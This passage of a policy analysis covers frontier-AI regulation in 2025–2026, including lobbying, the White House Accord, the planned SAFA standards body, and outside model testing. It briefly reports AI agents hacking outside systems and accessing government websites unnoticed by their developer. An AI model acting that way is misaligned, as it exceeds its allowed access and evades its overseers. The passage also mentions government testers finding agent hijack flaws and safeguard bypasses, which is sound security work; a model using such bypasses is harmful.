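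In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft pushed for the moratorium, according to the Financial Times. Amodei opposed it publicly, calling it too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws is probably the clearest test in the record of whether companies wanted binding rules. No federal law on frontier safety existed to replace the state laws, so a company that supported the moratorium was choosing no binding rules over several sets of them. A company could honestly believe that national rules would follow, but the moratorium would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to write them.

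President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed state regulation because differing laws would make compliance difficult. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would preempt many state laws, but Congress had not passed one by early December.

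In its June 2026 framework, OpenAI offers more in exchange for preemption than it did in 2025. The framework would require risk evaluations, incident reports, whistleblower protections and annual independent audits. California had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, and the framework would restore it nationally.

This rulebook would demand more of developers than the California law does, but preemption would also limit how strict the rules could get. If a future Congress did nothing about a new danger, California couldn't impose a stricter rule. Anthropic's June framework was more protective of state law, though the bill it circulated in October had broad preemption clauses that Amodei later disowned.

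### The EU code of practice

In Europe, a binding law, the AI Act, already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, which the European Commission received in July 2025, explains how they can do so. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it obeys the Act.

Independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national governments. Developers also met the drafters in separate workshops. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies better access than anyone else. The drafters could reasonably reply that they needed to know how developers test their models. Supporters of self-regulation in the United States make the same argument.

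OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Google warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code is some evidence that a company accepts the rules, since Meta's refusal shows that a large developer could decline. But it doesn't show that the company wanted them, because the Act applies whether or not it signs, and the code offers a clearer way to comply.

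The companies are now asking for a larger role. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favored industry practices developed alongside government oversight. They argued that these practices change quickly enough to address cybersecurity risks and could prevent a "race to the bottom". At the time, governments were examining several incidents in which AI models had hacked outside systems.

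An industry standard could take the place of a missing law in the United States, but in the EU it would more likely influence how officials interpret an existing one. If the Commission came to treat the industry's practices as proof of compliance, developers would write much of the detail of a binding rule. Anthropic's position here is closer to Google's than Amodei's American essays suggest.

### Federal lobbying

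Companies that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The early 2026 figures come from a list by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, and the latest figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

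| | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.57 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.20 |

Anthropic's spending nearly doubled over this period and OpenAI's rose by about 30%, while Meta's and Google's ended roughly where they started. Google was still spending more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

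Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the table's figures add up to $4.42 million, so the article seems to count more kinds of spending than the table does. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (24 Orë, 2026), from an Albanian news site, reports that the three companies spent nearly $6 million in the third quarter, a record for each. Their lobbying grew considerably on either count.

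These numbers are weak evidence of what the companies asked for. A lobbying report lists the subjects a company's lobbyists discussed and the offices they contacted, but not the positions they took. Anthropic's second-quarter report covers export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and Axios notes that the company's lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Treasury Secretary Bessent was helping to develop the plan for an AI version of FINRA. The report doesn't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists supported that plan, opposed it or didn't discuss it.

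The totals also combine unrelated subjects. In 2025 Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million while it sought permission to sell advanced chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta lobbied on children's safety, privacy and energy as well as AI. Anthropic was also contesting the Commerce Department's export controls in June, so some of its record spending may have had nothing to do with permanent rules.

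Even knowing who employs a lobbyist doesn't always reveal what position they are lobbying for. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for these five companies and Microsoft in the first quarter of 2026. Thirty of them belonged to firms that represented at least two of the six.

Federal lobbying reports leave out much of the companies' influence, including their lobbying in state capitals and Brussels. An executive who lobbies only occasionally doesn't have to register, so a chief executive's dinner with the president can go unreported. Most gifts to advocacy groups don't appear either, and for Anthropic these are much larger than its lobbying budget.

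### The 2026 midterms

The industry also spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Brockmans' gifts were personal, so the network's positions aren't necessarily OpenAI's, but they're hard to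 dismiss as irrelevant when the company's president is among the biggest donors.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations, the second in late July. The total is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

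Earle calls Public First Action a super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the recipient of Anthropic's money as a nonprofit associated with the network and says Anthropic barred it from using the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First. Earle also reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. If both accounts are right, that $3 million came from other donors or from money the restriction didn't cover. Such a restriction also has limited effect, because a group that can pay its staff with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

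Bores's primary in New York's 12th district was by far the most expensive contest. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million in his favor. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores, who wrote a state AI law, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of such laws.

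Both networks then became more cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It put $4.8 million into the South Carolina Senate race, where its candidate, Republican Darline Graham, lost. Public First had spent only $1.1 million on general election races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

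Election filings are better evidence of a group's position than lobbying reports because they show which candidates it supported or opposed, but they don't always show who did the work. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained that this concealed the consultants and advertisers who received the money. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the Federal Election Commission doesn't currently have enough members to act on the complaint.

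Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, given Anthropic's $40 million, but many of the largest donors are on that side, and Public First's spending for Bores didn't get him elected.

### What each company seems to want

A company that wants binding rules should be willing to support one that applies to itself, even if it gets no protection from other laws in return. Anthropic did this with SB 53, and it opposed the moratorium on state laws that several larger companies wanted. It has also given a lot of money to a group that campaigns for stricter rules, which suggests it isn't trying to avoid regulation.

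But Anthropic has been less willing to support strong enforcement. It asked California to drop penalties that would apply before any harm occurred, and its October 2026 draft would have allowed the government to block a model only in extreme cases. Its record is consistent with wanting rules, particularly ones close to what it already does. Supporting such rules could also raise its competitors' costs, and it isn't possible to tell from the lobbying record whether Anthropic is motivated by that or by concern about safety.

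OpenAI's lobbying until the end of 2025 looks mostly like an attempt to prevent state rules. It asked for federal rules instead, but its 2025 proposal was a voluntary partnership. Since June 2026 it has asked for a mandatory national system that would preempt state laws. This fits a company that wants a single set of predictable rules, though not necessarily light ones. Its request to strengthen SB 53 goes further, but would be more convincing if OpenAI lobbied for an actual bill.

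The description of a company seeking a single, lighter rulebook fits Google better than OpenAI. Google opposed SB 1047, asked for federal preemption before there was a federal safety law, and proposed an industry body whose audits may or may not be compulsory. It also signed the EU code, which shows that it will cooperate with a binding law once one exists.

Meta comes closest to simple opposition. It fought SB 1047, refused to sign the EU code and set up political committees to oppose state AI rules, although it has accepted voluntary commitments at the federal level. Nvidia's lobbying spending is harder to interpret because much of it seems to concern chip exports, but Huang's call to the White House in September was clearly an attempt to stop a new oversight body.

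The next Congress could provide a better test of whether OpenAI and Google want binding rules. Democrats might propose compulsory federal standards that leave states free to go further, as Amodei now prefers. The two companies would then have to decide whether they still wanted binding rules that didn't preempt state laws.

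## How much government supervision did the 2026 arrangements end up with?

The 2026 arrangements ended up with very little government supervision. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. By early December the administration had a page of voluntary promises from six companies and some deadlines for keeping them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning a standards body that would start without any government supervisor. Much of the reporting relies on anonymous sources, so the reasons for the change are less certain than the outcome.

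### The Bessent plan

The plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would have created an independent body to vet the safety of AI models and report to the SEC. Claims Journal attributed this to people who spoke anonymously because the plan wasn't public. They said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, and one said Trump had not yet seen it. A White House official said on the record only that the administration was considering several proposals.

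Bessent's plan was supposed to satisfy both Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which wanted more consistent treatment after the interventions in June. Both would have had a larger part in setting the standards, so AI companies would have helped write the rules even in the most closely supervised version. But banks would have helped too, and they have a reason to want strict tests because they are targets for hackers. No reports of the later arrangements describe a similar role for banks.

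Officials sped up their work in July after the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American ones and set off a fall in AI stocks. They wanted to give American companies more certainty. David Sacks instead responded to Kimi K3 by blaming America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

The plan left a lot open, including which tests the body would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC has long supervised FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organization, but it regulates securities markets, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies. Its authority over FINRA comes from a statute about brokers and exchanges that doesn't cover AI developers, so the administration would have needed an act of Congress to make membership compulsory.

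Claims Journal described the plan as closer to Trump's June order on voluntary review than to the export controls on Anthropic. The comparison with FINRA may have been mostly about structure, since nobody reported that the planned body would have FINRA's power to punish its members.

### The stalled executive order

On August 4, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies to clear up confusion about federal rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the meeting produced a new voluntary framework. This was probably the framework that the June order had given agencies 60 days to design. The government didn't publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed it. Some secrecy makes sense, because the June order called for classified tests of hacking ability.

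The administration had also drafted an executive order to create a public-private AI regulator, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. 李 writes that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan, summarizing the same reporting, writes that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and neither writer says whether the draft order was a later version of Bessent's plan.

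The two explanations are compatible. Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly called the White House in September, and officials who already disliked the order could have used the two executives' objections against it. But the explanations differ on how much responsibility the executives bear. If most officials opposed the order anyway, the calls may have changed little.

李 reports, again from unnamed sources, that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Officials with few AI experts could reasonably ask the companies for a first draft without giving up oversight. FINRA's staff also draft a rule before the SEC considers it, but the SEC has to approve or reject that rule by a legal deadline. The White House could still have done nothing with the three companies' standards, even if they were excellent.

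The request also went only to companies that already wanted a standards body. An agreement among them would not show that Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had reportedly opposed the order, accepted the same rules.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. Most of the details came out nine days later, from unnamed sources. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies were proceeding "on their own, without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called SAFA, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

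李 lists four planned tasks:

- Support testing by outsiders before a developer releases a model.
- Write standards for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made.
- Certify the organizations and individuals that audit AI developers.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complicated tests. They wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's.

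This choice affects how much the government would know. If SAFA relied on CAISI, federal engineers would at least see the models and the results. If SAFA built its own testing program, a developer could end its voluntary agreement with CAISI and still say that an outside body had tested its model. More testing would be good for safety, but the companies would also need to commit to keeping the government's tests.

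SAFA would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. The working group didn't expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if they consented and their models reached the threshold. Without a law behind it, SAFA can't require anything of companies that haven't joined. Its membership rules are unsettled.

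SAFA's enforcement powers are also unsettled, Stan notes. A private body could refuse to certify an auditor, publicly name a developer that ignored its standards, or expel a member. Members could also sign a contract that made them pay for violations. Any of these could work reasonably well if customers and insurers cared about SAFA's approval. But unlike a brokerage in FINRA, a developer that disliked a decision could simply leave.

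Starting without a supervisor could make strong enforcement legally risky as well. When competitors agree to exclude a rival or delay their products, they may violate antitrust law. Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange, which is also an SRO, show why supervision matters here:

- In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas securities dealer and wouldn't explain why. The Court let the dealer sue under antitrust law, because the SEC had no power to review that decision.
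- In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to review those.

SAFA would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*. If it refused to approve a competitor's model, no agency could review the refusal, and the competitor could argue that its rivals had conspired to keep it out. SAFA's lawyers might therefore advise it to keep its standards voluntary. The companies also have a selfish reason to want a government supervisor eventually, because it might protect them from such lawsuits.

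The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes common safety practices. 李 writes that they want SAFA to have more power to carry out its decisions and to take part directly in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organization. The warning is fair, because nobody has described SAFA's powers. Still, certifying auditors would add something new, because developers have no common list of qualified auditors.

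OpenAI still wanted government rules. The day before The Information's report, Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that he wanted national and international standards for frontier AI, according to Stan, but the companies seem to have decided not to wait for them. The detailed reports on SAFA date from late September, and the companies may have changed the plan since, particularly because the White House announced a different arrangement days later.

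### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump had lunch with technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of their companies. (He had decided to rename the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order he signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

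1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. They cover risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

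The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems and to meet regularly to establish standards. The promise about hacking followed a series of incidents. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC in the middle of the year without the company noticing. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, and the SEC would have supervised Bessent's regulator.

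Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. All six signatories are American, so the accord doesn't cover foreign developers such as Moonshot either.

The accord is broader than Hassabis's plan in that its controls would also apply during training, so they might catch a problem long before a release.

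The four layers resemble the checks on American public companies' accounts, which also include internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. But financial auditors compare a company's accounts with common accounting standards, and a board that answers to the SEC inspects the auditors. The accord has no common standards yet and nobody to inspect the auditors. SAFA could supply some of this if the companies launched it and every signatory agreed to use it.

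The accord also names no penalty or enforcer, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the government might never learn of a bad result. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company would keep the promise whether it asked its auditor to examine every model it uses internally or only to review its written procedures.

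Existing law might still punish some violations. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a public company that misleads them. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face either kind of case. But these laws punish false statements, so a company that accurately described its weak controls and then released a dangerous model would have little to fear from them.

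Trump presented the lack of enforcement as a strength, calling the accord "morally binding" and praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu concludes that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's response to the recent safety failures. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

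The text gives Amodei some support, since it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. But it sets no date or conditions for this, so a company that wanted to keep the arrangement voluntary could agree to that sentence as easily as one that wanted a law.

The public would probably have accepted more government supervision. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. These answers don't suggest much confidence in self-policing, though neither proves that people wanted a federal regulator.

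### The Senate on the same day

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, his bill for mandatory safety reviews. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Warner expected Congress not to return until after the midterm elections on November 3 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

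Cruz's objection is weak evidence about what the Senate wanted. Senators often request unanimous consent for bills they know will fail, to put an opponent on record. The procedure doesn't show how many of the other 98 senators agreed with Cruz or with the senator who made the request.

A Republican senator also sought binding rules. Earlier that month, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it too, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

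The more serious attempt was a draft bill that senators from both parties were negotiating. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws and given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It would also have let the government block unsafe models. No report of Bessent's plan mentioned such a power. But on the morning of the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

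Congress's failure to act mattered more than the failure of the executive order. Trump could have ordered agencies to work with a private standards body, but only a statute could have forced every frontier developer to join it and pay its fines.

### The task force and its deadlines

On the day of the accord, Trump told reporters that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name an official to lead White House policy on AI. Within a week he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

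Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating federal AI policy and mentions a 120-day deadline, which would fall around early February 2027. Coordinating federal agencies is different from policing companies, and although the force may recommend a regulator, creating it doesn't give its members new authority over any model.

The force met the six companies in early December, and the White House published the results on December 3. The accord itself had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now promised:

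| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

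These dates are an improvement. In October a company could say that it was working on all four layers, and nobody could contradict it. In January, journalists will be able to ask each of the six who its auditor is and when it expects to finish its controls. The government also announced the commitments officially, so reports of them don't depend on anonymous sources.

The commitments remain voluntary, and most would be easy for a large company to meet. Most of these companies already have safety staff they could designate as the internal team. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They must hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

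The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. During that month, an auditor could learn how a company works or help it write better standards, but couldn't yet check whether the company met them. If SAFA launches in early 2027, all six companies will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any. SAFA could then either approve the auditors already at work or tell its own founders to replace them.

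### Whether "under government oversight" is accurate

The table compares FINRA with the three arrangements. Everything known about the contents of the Bessent plan, and nearly everything known about SAFA's design, comes from unnamed sources.

| | FINRA | Bessent plan (unnamed sources) | SAFA (mostly unnamed sources) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership? | Yes, for firms that sell securities to the public | Not reported | No, and the rules for joining are unsettled | No |
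| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | Not reported, though the body would report to the SEC | No government agency | Each company sets its own internal standards |
| Who picks the auditor? | FINRA sends its own examiners | Not reported | Unsettled, though SAFA would certify auditors | The company |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not reported | Not set out | None |
| Appeal | To FINRA's council, the SEC and then federal court | Not reported | Not set out | None |

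FINRA operates under government oversight. Bessent's body probably would have too, if the SEC could reject its rules, but it is unclear from the reports whether the SEC would have had that power. The administration hasn't adopted the plan.

As the companies planned it in September, SAFA would be pure self-regulation rather than self-regulation under government oversight. They modeled it on FINRA but included no equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. SAFA could still acquire a supervisor later.

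The accord is harder to judge because the president signed it and his officials negotiated the deadlines. A company that missed one would embarrass an administration that had already shown in June, with Anthropic, how harshly it could act. That pressure may be enough to get six auditors hired by New Year's Eve. But no official can reject a company's standards, read an audit that the company wants to keep private, or fine a company for ignoring its auditor. The accord is therefore closer to self-regulation with government encouragement than to self-regulation under government oversight.

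The government probably learns more about frontier models from the voluntary review in Trump's June order and from CAISI's testing agreements, because its own experts can examine the models, though companies can decline both. If a model alarms officials, they can still use the export controls they used against Anthropic, and the accord sets no standard for when they may do so.

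## Does working with the companies compromise their future regulator?

Outside testers that work with the companies have still published unwelcome findings, but working with them has limited how much evidence the testers can publish and made at least one more careful about criticizing its partners. Both Thomas and OpenAI would build federal oversight around CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. If CAISI gets used to keeping developers happy as a partner, it may find it hard to regulate them strictly.

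### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026; Meta was not one of the five. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

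The agreements let CAISI assess models before and after release, CIO Dive reported. Companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testers need these versions because an ordinary model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, which hides what it could do for someone who got around the safeguards. By May, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

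No statute makes a company sign an agreement or stay in one, and outside access generally comes with a nondisclosure agreement, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A company that wanted less scrutiny could hand over its next model a little later instead of withdrawing. But a developer that refused to cooperate in the summer of 2026 would have been refusing the same department whose export controls had just taken Anthropic's newest models offline.

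The clearest public accounts of what CAISI has found come from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote that American and British government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it restructured the safeguards as a result. These are real improvements, though companies naturally prefer to publicize problems they have already solved.

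CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, and Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. That month the administration finalized its voluntary tests of hacking ability, but an official didn't say how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

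The UK's AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than CAISI does. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that Google DeepMind was the only major lab to have given the institute any pre-release access. Cooperation improved in late 2024, when the British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, and they sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

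The main difference is money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. It also has no permanent director.

### Information

Lawmakers who don't understand a technology usually ask the people who do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have their own interests at stake. The problem is worse with frontier AI because the companies also own the models that a regulator would need to test.

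The best-documented example involves METR, a nonprofit evaluator, rather than a government agency. METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, for a combined workload of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wrote that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

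Outsiders can't properly check that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information, and METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if a race between labs is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same material. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different number.

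Still, METR could publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its report included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, which they wouldn't if a company had quietly edited the report.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with the less reassuring view it held privately. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's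 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An industry can also gain influence over an agency by giving it more technical material than it can process, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), calls "information capture." An agency with $10 million a year would be easy to overwhelm this way.

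### Staff

People have moved between the developers, their investors and the government in several directions. The table lists some of them.

| Person | In industry | In government | Newer role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House adviser on AI | Reportedly considered for a SAFA post |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI | CAISI, under two administrations | OpenAI Foundation board; reportedly considered for a SAFA post |
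| Elizabeth Kelly | None at a frontier developer before government | First director of the AI Safety Institute | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair of the White House task force |
| Emil Michael | Senior executive at Uber | Under secretary of defense | Vice chair of the task force |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI | White House science and technology director | Reportedly helps manage CAISI |

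李 names Krishnan among the people SAFA's working group had discussed for chief executive, chair and scientific advisers. Others were Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, Arati Prabhakar, who ran science policy in the Biden White House, and David Friedberg, an investor who co-hosts a podcast with David Sacks. The working group hadn't approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of the kind of person the companies want than of who will get the jobs. Former officials would give SAFA useful contacts in both parties. But officials who hope for such a job may hesitate to annoy the companies that would offer it.

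Christiano has the most direct conflict. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. In September 2026 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. The foundation announced the appointment while he still had a role at CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. A commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that AI companies had already captured much of the AI safety field, and that his new position would make it harder for him to speak frankly about them.

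That prediction may be wrong, since a safety expert on OpenAI's board could stop a bad decision that an outsider would only hear about later. But Christiano can't easily do both jobs. Federal employees need a waiver to take part in a government matter that affects their own finances or those of an organization they help to direct, and the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. If he remains a federal employee, he would probably have to stay out of CAISI's decisions about OpenAI, which are among those where his knowledge would be most useful.

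METR has closer personal ties to the companies than an auditor normally would. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as a project inside a research center that Christiano founded. 李 lists Barnes as another possible scientific adviser to SAFA. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

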